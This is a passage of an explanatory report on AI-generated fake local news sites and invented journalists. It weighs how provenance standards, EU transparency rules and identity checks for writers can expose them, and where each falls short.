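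Surrey Speak also illustrated a report on a murderer's sentencing with an AI-generated portrait of the victim, Melissa Blimkie. A relative called the use of the image "concerning". The site illustrated a story about a violent robbery with a picture of an elderly woman fighting off her attacker. The victim's son said the woman wasn't his mother. In *AI images distort NZ fatal crashes, emergency incidents*, Lee (2026) found a Facebook page in New Zealand doing much the same with fatal accidents. Pictures like these can hurt a family even if hardly anyone else sees them.

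The people harmed had nobody at Surrey Speak to hold accountable. The site named no owner, and nobody answered its listed phone number or email address. Vescera found that it had contact details in common with ADGTech, a technology company that operates in Canada and India. One of the company's directors said its chief executive "is the one who looks after that". ADGTech denied operating the site or controlling what it published. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning sued over BNN's story, but Azaroff would first have to prove who ran Surrey Speak.

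Techdirt's *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (2026), a reprint of a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, reports that News-USA Today had quoted five invented EFF experts within two months. EFF complained to the site, but nobody answered its messages. On 9 June, after the complaint, the site quoted another invented person, "Jared Cohen", as an EFF executive director.

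One of the fake experts appeared in an article about a 3D model of a game character. That looks more like a program adding an impressive source wherever it can than a campaign against EFF. Another was called "Sarah Chen", and Acutus, Space Daily and the Brownsville website also had invented people with the surname Chen. The surname is common, but the repetition may also come from language models reusing a small stock of names.

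Like stolen bylines, false quotes from real people are harder to spot than invented names. EFF reported in September 2025 that the site WebProNews had attributed invented statements to two EFF employees. For one of them, it cited an article in The Verge that doesn't seem to exist. A reader who saw the citation would have thought there were two sources when there were none. The Arabian Post removed another false article after EFF contacted an editor there, but WebProNews did not reply to a message.

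Officials have also had to deal with false crime reports. Police in a New Jersey city asked the public to ignore a NewsBreak story about a fatal shooting. Kennedy describes the story as apparently written entirely by AI. Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* describes a Hoodline article, recommended by Google News, that accused a California district attorney of murder. The article cited the district attorney's office, so the software had apparently confused the prosecutor with the defendant.

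### Outlets whose work is copied

London News North, one of a group of AI-generated local sites, published a story about a school in Enfield becoming apartments for older people. According to a Press Gazette investigation quoted in *A group of AI-generated local news websites* (Tameez, 2026), the site seems to have lifted the story from Greenwich Time, a Connecticut newspaper that was writing about the American town of Enfield, not the one in north London. Such copying takes a newspaper's work and turns an accurate report into a false one.

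An investigation by the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn, quoted in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* (Deck, 2026), found that at least three real journalists had stories on their author pages at centraljersey.com that they had not written. If one of those stories is wrong, readers will blame the reporter named on it.

The copying is well documented, but the loss of income is not. Dimitriadis told Vescera that AI-written sites could reduce real newsrooms' income by competing for advertising. Surrey Speak carried no advertising, so it can't have taken any from nearby newsrooms, though it may have taken some of their readers. Interlochen Public Radio found that Prism credits other outlets only in photo captions, and not always there. Readers may therefore never learn which newsroom did the reporting.

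In the Médiamétrie study of French audiences, the AI-written sites received about one percent as much reading time as news sites. If people would otherwise have spent all of that time on real news, the industry would have lost about one percent of its reading time, which is a rough upper limit for this group of sites. A small outlet could lose a far larger share if one site rewrites its stories every day.

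### Effects on readers' trust

Local news has more trust to lose than national news. In a September 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 70 percent of Americans trusted local news organisations and 56 percent trusted national ones, according to BirminghamWatch. Ten years earlier, 82 percent trusted local ones. But the decline can't be attributed to synthetic newsrooms, since part of that period came before ChatGPT and trust in institutions of all kinds has been falling. Arenberg also blames politicians' attacks and the news media's mistakes.

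An experiment in Germany provides better evidence of cause and effect, though it tested AI images rather than fake news sites. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two randomly assigned picture quizzes. One group tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones and got 28 percent of the answers right. The other group was asked where real pictures were taken and got 88 percent right.

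The AI quiz raised people's concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also reduced their trust in every outlet and platform the researchers asked about, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung, though only by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. In an earlier version of the paper, Campante and colleagues estimated the fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations.

People who had taken the AI quiz nevertheless used the newspaper more. Compared with the other group, their daily visits rose by about 2.5 percent over the next three days and about 1.5 percent over two weeks. After five months, they were 1.2 percentage points more likely to still subscribe. Because few readers cancelled in either group, that difference amounted to nearly a third fewer cancellations.

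Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Suppose AI fakes make most sources less reliable by an amount Δ, but a newspaper that checks its material limits its own loss to αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Readers then trust the newspaper less than before, but its lead over other sources grows by

(1 − α)Δ

and it becomes more worth paying for.

This probably applies less to a struggling local paper. About 94 percent of the participants already subscribed to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, one of Germany's most respected newspapers, and the rise in visits came from heavy readers, while people who rarely visited the site did not visit more. In a follow-up with a different sample in February 2026, the quiz no longer increased concern about misinformation, perhaps because most readers were already aware of the problem. Local outlets are trying the same appeal anyway. Vancity Lookout's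 *Fake AI generated news is a threat to local news* used the exposure of Surrey Speak to tell readers there was "a way to fight back".

The experiment also suggests that warnings can reduce trust among people who have never seen a fake news site. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of whether lessons about AI help people recognise false news, cites research showing that people encounter misinformation less often than commonly assumed, while public concern about it is fairly high. Most synthetic newsrooms have few readers, so news reports about them may affect trust more than the sites do. The false stories that reached millions of people through Google Discover are exceptions.

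### Feared effects on AI systems

Azaroff worried that the false story about him would turn up in AI-powered searches. Vescera doesn't report that it did, but the Brownsville case shows his fear is reasonable. A false page can do damage through an AI assistant even with a small audience, because the only person who asks about a candidate or a company may be about to vote or sign a contract.

Angela Misri, a journalism professor at Toronto Metropolitan University, fears a broader decline, with AI systems taking in less real news and more of one another's output. She told Vescera that AI systems treat a claim from Facebook the same as one from Reuters. Her statement is too strong for live search, because Google's AI features rely on ranking systems that consider a site's quality. It may be more accurate when only one page addresses the question.

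Nobody has shown that a model learned a false story from any of these sites during training. If a model released after June 2026 can describe the retired teacher and her 73 subscribers from The Editorial's article with web search turned off, it almost certainly learned about her in training, though possibly from Werdmuller's post. Distinctive phrases from the site's articles on Taiwan would test his theory better, because fewer people had reason to repeat them.

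## Standards and laws for showing who published a text

Three voluntary schemes let publishers show who they are in a form that software can read. Content Credentials attach a signed record to a file, the Journalism Trust Initiative assesses how a newsroom works, and a trust.txt file shows which associations an outlet belongs to. European law requires some publishers to label AI-written text and name their owners.

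### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the technical standard for Content Credentials. Its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. C2PA's *FAQs* describe the cryptography, which works in much the same way for an article as for a photograph:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of the article, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
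2. It adds statements about the article, such as which program created it and whether AI was involved.
3. It signs the hash and the statements with a secret key. A certificate identifies the key's holder.
4. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

Suppose a site signs a story saying that the Mill Street bridge will reopen in March. If someone later changes "March" to "May", a check of the signature fails. The check still succeeds if the site invented the March date, because the text hasn't changed since the site signed it.

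A successful check doesn't show that a person wrote the story either. According to IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), a guide from the news industry's technical standards body, software that reads credentials only extracts the information the creator or publisher put in them and confirms that nobody has tampered with it, without testing for AI. A publisher could sign a chatbot's article without disclosing the use of AI, and the signature would still be valid.

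A C2PA signature may not name the publisher. Since version 2.0 of the standard, the signer has typically been an application, service or device, as C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains. Certification authorities on C2PA's Trust List issue certificates to products that pass its conformance programme. In the programme's first phase, applicants only had to declare that they met the requirements, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). If an honest newspaper and a synthetic newsroom used the same signing service, their signatures would be equally valid.

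To add its own name, a publisher must sign an identity assertion with a separate certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose, and software that follows the identity standard must recognise the list. Applicants fill in a questionnaire about their news output and company, and IPTC's *Verified News Publishers List application* asks for the name of a registered legal entity. IPTC then decides whether to accept them, checking that they publish journalistic news but not judging its quality or truth. Members include Agence France-Presse, Deutsche Welle and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, according to IPTC's *Origin Verified News Publishers List*.

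The identity certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. IPTC expects most of the expense to be connecting the signing system to a newsroom's other software, which may be hard for a paper with three employees.

C2PA (2026) announced support for plain text documents only in February. Version 2.4 of its standard offers three ways to attach a credential to text, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library. The credential can go in the HTML code of a web page, in a comment block in a structured file, or in plain text as a string of invisible characters that survive copying and pasting.

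The invisible version is bulky because each byte of the credential becomes one character. A five-kilobyte credential would add about 5,000 invisible characters, roughly the number of visible characters in an 800-word article. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) brought the method to the attention of the committee that oversees the Unicode character standard but did not recommend a response.

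A credential also does little against rewriting. If UpNorthLive had signed its report about the chicken farmer Jonah Ezell, Prism's version would have lacked that signature, but Prism could have signed its version itself. A trusted timestamp records that a signature existed at a given time, so it might help show which outlet published first, but the reader would need to find both articles.

C2PA says more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials, but that figure doesn't measure how many news articles carry them. The examples in IPTC's July 2026 guide are mostly cameras, phones, editing software and social platforms. France Télévisions signs its daily news videos, but IPTC names no newspaper that signs its text. A missing credential is therefore no evidence against an article today. IPTC hopes a missing credential will eventually be a warning sign, which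 would penalise honest papers that couldn't afford to take part.

### The Journalism Trust Initiative

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, started the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) to set a common standard for newsroom practices. About 130 media organisations, journalists' associations, companies and other groups drew up the standard under the European Committee for Standardisation. Its criteria cover transparency, independence and ethics.

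An outlet taking part in JTI evaluates itself against the standard and can then choose an outside audit, which leads to certification. Participation is therefore much weaker evidence than a certificate. A synthetic newsroom could invent a corrections desk in its self-evaluation, which an auditor could check by asking to speak to the people who work there.

The published totals for the Journalism Trust Initiative combine certified outlets with those that have only registered. More than 2,000 outlets in 119 countries had registered by March 2025, and the initiative has since reported over 2,600 in 135 countries. The initiative's *Two hundred and fifty media outlets across Latin America* reports that 250 outlets in the region began the process over about a year and 14 (5.6 percent) obtained certification. If the same share applied to all 2,600, about 150 outlets would be certified worldwide,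 though the real number could well be higher because many outlets elsewhere have had longer to finish.

Certification describes a newsroom as it was when the auditor examined it. The auditor doesn't check each article, and a new owner can dismiss the staff who earned the certificate. That owner could still benefit from the publication's reputation until the certificate expired or the certifier withdrew it.

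### trust.txt

A trust.txt file is a short list that an organisation posts on its website. A newspaper's file lists the associations the newspaper belongs to, and each association's file lists its members. If each file lists the other organisation, software can treat the membership as confirmed. According to a draft specification submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, the aim is to make existing networks of trust visible to search engines, platforms and advertisers. The file's design is based on robots.txt and on ads.txt, which lists the companies allowed to sell a site's advertising space.

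Nobody checks the news itself. A synthetic newsroom can claim membership of any association, but the claim stays unconfirmed unless the association also lists the site. An operator could get round this by inventing an association. For example, Drew Chapin, who set up 17 sites, could have bought another domain for $10, called it a press association and had all 18 sites confirm one another. The files are therefore useful only to software that can already identify which associations have real members and admission rules.

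JournalList, the nonprofit behind trust.txt, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that each publisher must enter a credit card number and post its own file, because otherwise one malicious payer could prop up many websites. There seem to be exceptions, because AAM (2023), which audits publishers' audiences, announced that all its clients had become JournalList members.

The network had about 3,000 publishers in February 2025, according to *trust.txt*, a profile of the format. The file can also be out of date. If a newspaper is sold and its association doesn't update its list, the new owner gets the confirmation along with the domain.

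### Two newsrooms apply for all three

In the example of the town with the closed bridge, the honest newspaper has three employees, is a registered company and belongs to its state's press association. Its competitor is a synthetic newsroom with invented reporters. That newsroom's owner could stay anonymous or register a company.

| What they apply for | Honest paper | Synthetic newsroom, anonymous owner | Synthetic newsroom, registered company |
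|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from a signing tool | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Place on IPTC's publisher list | Yes, if it can pay for the certificate | No, unless it lies about its legal entity | Possibly |
| JTI self-evaluation | Yes | Yes, with false answers | Yes, with false answers |
| JTI certificate | Yes, if it passes the audit | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| trust.txt link to the state press association | Yes, if the association posts a file | No | Only if the association admits it |
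| trust.txt link to an invented association | No reason to want one | Yes | Yes |

The honest newspaper can get every useful item in the table, but each one takes money or staff time. The anonymous operator can get the items that nobody checks. Registering a company improves the operator's chances of passing IPTC's review, which covers the publisher's identity but not the accuracy of its articles.

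Even so, registration makes the operator easier to hold accountable. Replacing one of Chapin's sites would cost about $20, while an identity certificate would cost $500, and an operator who lost the certificate after being exposed could not replace it just by buying another domain name. For a site that earns $20,000 a month, the amount estimated earlier for Space Daily, $500 is less than a day's revenue. The price alone would therefore not deter a successful advertising business, but having its owner's name on record might.

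These checks are weaker still when someone buys an established newspaper. If Brown Brothers Media had bought the honest paper, it would have acquired a real company, an association membership and perhaps a JTI certificate. IPTC, the auditor and the press association would each have had to notice what had changed.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

These schemes are voluntary, but publishers in the European Union must comply with Article 50 of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who professionally uses AI to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that they used AI. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

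The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment to the Act, did not delay this disclosure duty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the Omnibus gave extra time only for Article 50(2), which requires AI developers to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The disclosure duty doesn't cover AI-written articles published before 2 August 2026, so the sites' large archives can stay unlabelled.

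The guidelines interpret "public interest" broadly. A summary of a town council's decision counts, as does a lifestyle article about diets for a disease, but a fantasy novel doesn't. A chatbot's news summary that only the user who requested it can see doesn't count either, because it hasn't been published.

They interpret the exemption narrowly. A reviewer with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a written editorial policy is not enough, and any substantial AI change after an editor's approval ends the exemption. If Acutus had been publishing for Europeans after 2 August, it would almost certainly have failed this test, because its software did the reviewing and the site named nobody responsible.

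The label must also be clear when the reader first sees the text. Under the guidelines, a disclosure hidden in terms of use is not enough, because people often don't read them. The French local site that mentions its automated writing in its legal notice would therefore have to put that disclosure where readers can see it. If Prism ran a site for European towns, its disclosure page would probably not be enough either.

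But a site can comply with Article 50 without naming anyone responsible for its content, as long as it labels every article as AI-generated. Article 50 doesn't ban invented bylines either. A person or company has to take responsibility only if the publisher uses the exemption to leave off the label, and the guidelines say their contact details should then be easy to find.

It is also hard to prove that a claimed review never happened. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to compliance, calls for publishers to describe their review process and staff in general terms, but does not require them to document the review of each article. Without records like those Acutus left exposed, an authority would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a publisher putting out more articles than its staff could have checked.

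The code's section on labelling had 192 signatories by September 2026, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). They include the Lithuanian news sites Delfi, 15min and Lrytas and several Greek ones, but many of the others are marketing agencies, consultancies and software companies. The section for AI developers had 95 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

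The developers' duty may be more useful against synthetic newsrooms, whose operators have little reason to label their articles voluntarily. The code treats passages shorter than 200 tokens (pieces of words) as too short to watermark reliably, but most news articles are longer. If a chatbot leaves a reliable watermark, an investigator could find it even when the publisher hides its use of AI. An operator could try to avoid detection by rewriting the text with another program or using a model that leaves no watermark.

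Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two. If Brown Brothers Media earns the $100,000 a month estimated earlier, the most it could be fined is $36,000 per fine. That might be less than the cost of hiring enough editors to review everything it publishes.

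Anyone with reason to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. The law also covers publishers outside the EU that expect European readers, though collecting a fine from an anonymous owner abroad may be difficult. Search engines and hosts that only pass on the articles have no duty to label them under this rule. No authority seems to have announced a fine for an unlabelled news article in the four months since the labelling duty began.

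### The European Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act deals more directly with who is behind an outlet. Under Article 6, which has applied since August 2025, news providers must give readers easy access to their legal name, contact details and the names of owners who can influence their decisions. They must also name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. A publisher that used a shell company to conceal its owners would therefore break the law even if it listed the shell's correct address.

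The Act applies to services that exercise editorial responsibility, which it defines as effective control over what they publish and how they organise it. The operator of a fully automated site could argue that nobody exercises such control and that the site is therefore not a news provider. The argument is weak where a person chooses the topics, as Acutus's operator apparently did. An operator who made this argument would also find it hard to claim the editorial exemption in the AI Act.

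Article 18 gives news providers a reason to identify themselves. They can submit a declaration to very large online platforms, such as Facebook, stating that they meet the ownership rules, are editorially independent of governments and parties, and answer to a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body. They must also state in it that they don't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

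If the platform accepts the declaration, it must generally warn the outlet before removing its content, explain why and give it 24 hours to reply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026). In EBU's *Commission guides Big Tech through EMFA* (2026), Europe's public broadcasters welcomed the guidance as protection against unjustified removal.

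A dishonest publisher could get the same protection by making a false declaration, and a day's delay could help a site whose false story attracts most of its readers within hours. The platform decides whether to accept a declaration, and if it doubts that the outlet answers to a regulator or self-regulatory body, it must ask that body. The Act's introductory text suggests JTI as one source of evidence. JTI would help most if platforms distinguished certified outlets from those that had only evaluated themselves. Article 18 covers platforms but not search engines, so a declaration does not affect how Google Search ranks a site.

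### National laws and free speech

Some countries required websites to identify their publishers long before ChatGPT. A 2004 French law requires professional publishers to name their company and a director of publication. Violations can lead to a year in prison and a €75,000 fine. Jean-Marc Manach uses these legal notices to trace some of the owners, but the law hasn't stopped the sites, and his list of them keeps growing.

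The United States has no comparable general duty. California's 2018 bot law comes closest to covering some synthetic newsrooms. It forbids using a bot to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. But it defines a bot as an account whose activity is almost entirely automated, so an operator who chooses topics and publishes articles manually could argue that it doesn't apply. The state's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text.

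Federal election law exempts news stories from its spending rules unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. Sites that look like newspapers, such as the Kalamazoo Beacon, could try to claim this exemption, and voters can't judge the claim without knowing who owns them.

Any broader American law would meet constitutional objections. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A law requiring every news site to name its writers could likewise expose whistleblowers and critics of local officials. Supporters of disclosure can point to *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), in which the court upheld rules requiring political advertisements to identify who paid for them. A law requiring sites that promote a candidate to disclose their funders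 would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one covering all news sites.

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the leading opinion said the government may punish lies told to obtain money. That exception may or may not cover the false credentials of Space Daily's invented NASA engineer. The false biography probably helped the site earn advertising revenue, but the money came from advertisers, not from the readers it deceived.

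Provenance standards can threaten anonymity even when no law requires their use. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and forced suppression of speech. Partly because of these risks, C2PA leaves names out of its core standard, and the identity assertion can name a publisher without naming the reporter.

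French law offers a similar compromise for people who run websites without making a business of it. They may remain anonymous to the public if their hosting company knows who they are, so a court can still find them. This protects a local critic better than a public register would, but it works only if the host has checked the name. A publisher can get around it by buying a $10 domain and giving a foreign host a false identity.

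## Verifying that a journalist is a real person

A publisher can follow every rule about disclosing its owners and still print work by a writer none of its staff has met. In 2025 at least six publications ran and later removed articles by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard. Business Insider published two of her first-person essays in April, including one about having a first child at 45. On 7 May Wired published her feature about couples who marry inside games such as Minecraft. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, could not trace many of the people Blanchard had quoted and found no record of a journalist with her name.

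Jacob Furedi, who runs Dispatch, a publication for long reported features, had alerted Press Gazette to Blanchard. In August she pitched him a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that supposedly trained death investigators. Furedi thought ChatGPT had written the pitch, though it otherwise suited Dispatch perfectly. He told her he could find nothing about the town, which does not exist. She answered that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and that she had pieced the story together partly from public records requests. When he asked to see the requests, she ignored the question.

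Wired had already caught Blanchard in a different way. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* reports that she could not supply the details Wired's payments system needed and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran her article through two AI-text detectors, and both classified it as likely human-written. After looking more closely at the story, Wired concluded that AI had fabricated it. Wired admitted that the piece had skipped a proper fact-check and a senior edit, which first-time contributors should generally get, and said it had taken steps to prevent a repeat. Business Insider eventually removed 38 essays over doubts about who wrote them or whether they were true. Its editor-in-chief told staff that it had "bolstered our verification protocols" but did not describe the new checks.

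One editor had turned Blanchard down after she sent him two academic papers with her name pasted over the real authors' names. He later wrote that he might have believed her if he had seen her bylines in well-known publications.

Nobody has established who Margaux Blanchard was. Tobitt (2025) reports in *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard* that an X account in her name denied using AI, then argued that freelancers "often use pen names". Someone who had already fooled Rolling Stone under the name Andrew Frelon then claimed responsibility in a post tagged "satire" and "fiction".

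### The finance writers and the wider record

Four apparently invented finance writers, Nikolai Kuznetsov, Reuben Jackson, Luis Aureliano and Joe Liebkind, had more than 1,000 articles between them in over 30 outlets. For *Prolific finance journalists facing questions over identities*, Waugh (2026) asked all four to prove they were real, and none did. None of the outlets could vouch for them either. One editor had regularly exchanged messages with Jackson but had never got him onto a video call.

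Articles under the four names often praised cryptocurrencies that the Israeli public relations firm Market Across promoted. Kuznetsov's old website gave the same address as InBound Junction, a company with the same founders as Market Across, and the finance site Benzinga had tagged Jackson's articles "Market Across". The firm's managing partner, Itai Elizur, replied that it employs no journalists and that its staff do not operate the profiles. He also suggested that the allegations might come from two former employees whom the company is suing. The address and the tag are good evidence of a connection, but they don't show who wrote the articles. Kuznetsov's first article dates from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, so a person probably wrote at least the early articles.

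The first four had still not come forward when Waugh (2026) raised questions about four more in *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*. One of the second four, Sadie Ann Williamson, claimed to have worked for Deloitte and coached at a rugby club in Auckland, but neither organisation had any record of her (PPC Land, 2026).

Press Gazette also keeps a running tracker of AI failures in journalism, *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), which listed 30 episodes by 18 September 2026. Identity checks on outside contributors would have been relevant to only about seven. In about 18, the newsroom or writer was real and had misused AI or failed to spot its output. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller, for example, defended using AI for a Wall Street Journal column by saying, "My name is on the piece." In the other five, the publisher or its supplier attached the wrong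 name. Ventures Media, which publishes Elle in Belgium, invented journalists and called it a test. Cleveland.com put a real reporter's byline on a story she had not written, which appeared during her honeymoon.

### What each check proves

The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Check | What a pass shows | Cost | How an impostor can beat it | Who can use the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
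| Video call | Somebody can discuss the story live | 15 minutes | AI face or voice, hired stand-in | The editor |
| Past editors | An earlier client knew someone by this name | A few emails | Borrowed career, long-used false name | The editor |
| Payment and tax details | A bank or tax office has this name on file | Little, since the outlet must pay anyway | Forged or stolen identity documents | The publisher |
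| Press card or union membership | The issuer accepted this person | A call, plus the journalist's fees | Forged card, real member's name | The editor, or anyone if the register is public |
| Journalist database or LinkedIn | Bylines exist, or the platform checked something | Minutes | Invented biography, accumulated bylines | Readers and software |
| Signed identity claim | A named checker confirmed an identity | From nothing to thousands of dollars a year | Careless or dishonest checker, stolen key | Software, and readers if it displays the claim |

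By talking to a writer, an editor can check whether they know their subject as well as what they look like. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, Tom Zeller Jr., who runs the science magazine Undark, describes an elaborate pitch about soldiers with low IQ scores in the Vietnam War. The writer refused a video meeting but eventually agreed to talk. She turned out to be a young woman, perhaps a child, who did not know the material in her pitch and said she was in Pakistan.

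A video call alone does not prove a journalist's identity, because AI can imitate a face. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with AI imitations of colleagues. A call is stronger evidence when someone who knows the real person can check it. The Markup (2026) interviewed a job candidate who claimed to live in Morrisville, North Carolina, and said it felt freezing there on a day when the temperature was 82 degrees Fahrenheit. The interviewer sent a screenshot to a publication that had supposedly employed him, and a contact there replied that he was not the man they had hired. This check would have failed if the candidate had used AI to imitate the real employee's face.

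A reference can also confirm a false name in good faith. In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, magazine editor Steve Dinneen describes receiving a pitch from a "Joseph Wales" about spying between London fried-chicken shops. The founder of a Chicago marketing agency told Dinneen, "Joseph worked for us." Dinneen traced the writer to Nairobi, and on a video call the man gave his name as Wilson Kaharua. He had apparently worked for the agency, but it had known him only by his pen name.

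References don't help when an impostor claims a real journalist's career. In June 2026, Science published an article by someone posing as Caroline Williams, an established British science writer. The impostor dealt with editors and sources only by email. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, reports that the impostor asked for quotes from scientists Williams had known for years, and that Science paid the impostor. At Nature, two experienced editors, one of whom knew Williams personally, became suspicious only after several rounds of emails.

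Editors exposed the fraud by contacting the real Williams. The best check against a borrowed identity is to contact the real person using details found independently of the pitch, which takes one email or call. This step is easy to forget because, as Brookshire (2026) points out in *2-Factor Authorification*, a busy editor who sees a familiar name in the inbox may overlook the address or assume that the writer has a new one.

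Payment details have exposed several impostors, but often too late. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of a columnist only after publishing the column, when an invoice arrived in a different name. Asking for these details before publication would take no extra work, but it wouldn't have stopped Kaharua, who said he had bought a fake driving licence on the dark web and used it to open a PayPal account as Joseph Wales. His American phone number cost $3.99 a month. Tax records are harder to fake, and American publishers can ask the tax authority whether a name and taxpayer number match, but most freelancers abroad don't have such a number.

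A press card is only as reliable as its issuer's checks. AI image tools can produce a convincing picture of a card, so an editor should confirm it with the issuer. Online profiles are the easiest evidence to consult but among the weakest. Muck Rack, a directory of journalists' work, listed 526 articles by Reuben Jackson, which shows that editors often published work under that name but doesn't prove that he exists. LinkedIn can mark a profile as verified after checking an identity document or a work email address. The email check shows only that someone controls an address at the company's domain, so the owner of a synthetic newsroom might be able to give every invented reporter an address that passes.

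Signed identity claims, which a writer or publisher can attach to Content Credentials, are the only item in the table designed for software to read. For example, Adobe lets people attach a LinkedIn-verified name to their images, though this claim is only as reliable as LinkedIn's check.

Confirming that a journalist is real does not show who wrote an article. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that one named person was producing more than 50 stories a day for the business site, which leaves less than ten minutes for each in an eight-hour day. An article published under a false identity can also be accurate. Zeller calls the impostor's Science article accurate, although Cutts notes that two of its quotes came from other writers' stories. In Blanchard's case, checking the facts would have worked at least as well as checking her passport, because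 a search for the town or a call to one of her sources could have exposed her before publication.

### The case for pseudonyms

Requiring all reporters to publish their verified real names would endanger some of them. In 2009 the BBC's Urdu service published a diary by "Gul Makai" about life under the Taliban in Pakistan's Swat valley. The BBC knew that the writer was Malala Yousafzai, then 11. Taliban gunmen shot her in 2012, after her identity became public.

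A private register carries some of the same risk, because hackers can steal it and courts or governments can demand it. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes an Anthropic investigation that found security-linked operators using AI to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts. If such operators obtained a central list of reporters' real names, they would not have to work out who those reporters were.

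Fake writers also make editors wary of real newcomers. "I have to be mistrustful of anyone new who approaches me," Brendan Maher, features editor of Nature, told Zeller. Dinneen said that AI pitches push him back towards writers he already trusts, which leaves his magazine without new voices. One of his public requests for ideas drew about 300 responses. Calling each person for 15 minutes would take 75 hours, but calling only the ten most promising writers would take two and a half. Newcomers can pass such a call as easily as veterans because it doesn't require published work.

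Trusting only established names would be unfair and wouldn't keep impostors out. The fake Caroline Williams got into Science under the kind of name that cautious editors prefer. Strict paperwork requirements can also exclude honest people. A freelancer abroad may have good reasons to ask for PayPal, and Kaharua said he took an English-sounding name because he thought English-language publications would be more comfortable with it. His explanation suggests that some writers hide their names to avoid prejudice, though it doesn't excuse his invented stories.

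Official identity schemes also risk letting a government decide who counts as a journalist. Turkey's presidency controls the country's official press card and has cancelled hundreds of them. In 1985 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights concluded that Costa Rica could not require people to join a journalists' association to practise journalism. Voluntary cards can also exclude people. France's goes only to those who earn most of their income from journalism, which rules out many part-time and new freelancers. If search engines favoured cardholders, a voluntary card would start to work like a licence.

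### Verifying a name without publishing it

An editor can avoid much of this by verifying the writer privately and telling readers that the publication knows who the writer is. The BBC could have said this about Gul Makai. Blanchard's "pen names" defence fails because none of her editors knew who she was. For small papers, an outside body such as a union or a press freedom group could check the writer's identity and sign a statement that it has identified the writer as a real person, without giving the name. It could then delete the documents it checked, which would leave much less to steal, though a court could no longer use them to find the writer.

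Private checks work only if someone carries them out. Mina recounts how OpenAI discovered an Iran-based influence operation that had placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented writers. One, by "Ervin B. Hoskins", reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with columns for years. The paper's publisher trusted PeaceVoice and did not check Hoskins's identity, and PeaceVoice did not know that he was invented. A publication that states "the author's identity is known to us" should therefore say who carried out the check.

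The larger weakness is that a dishonest outlet can vouch for writers it has invented. Roush (2026) reports in *The fake Forbes websites with AI content* that Forbes has confirmed that two sites, Forbes LA and Forbes Liechtenstein, are fakes. They publish dozens of stories a day under the names of contributors who are extremely difficult to trace. Either site could publish a cryptographically signed statement that it had verified every contributor, but readers would have no reason to believe it unless they already trusted the site. Established companies can make the same false claim, as Justin Brown did when he wrote that Brown Brothers Media's writers were "real people".

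An independent verifier would have to meet the staff directly. Fifteen-minute video calls with the nearly 40 reporters on Prism's Grand Traverse site would take about ten hours. To pass, the company would need either 40 people or very good AI video. It could more easily drop the invented names and pay one real person to sign everything. Readers could then hold that person accountable, but he or she might not have read any of the articles.

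The verifier must also be independent of the outlet. An operator who can invent a press association for a trust.txt file can also invent an identity-checking service, so readers, search engines and AI assistants would still have to decide which verifiers to believe.

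## How search engines and assistants can screen their sources

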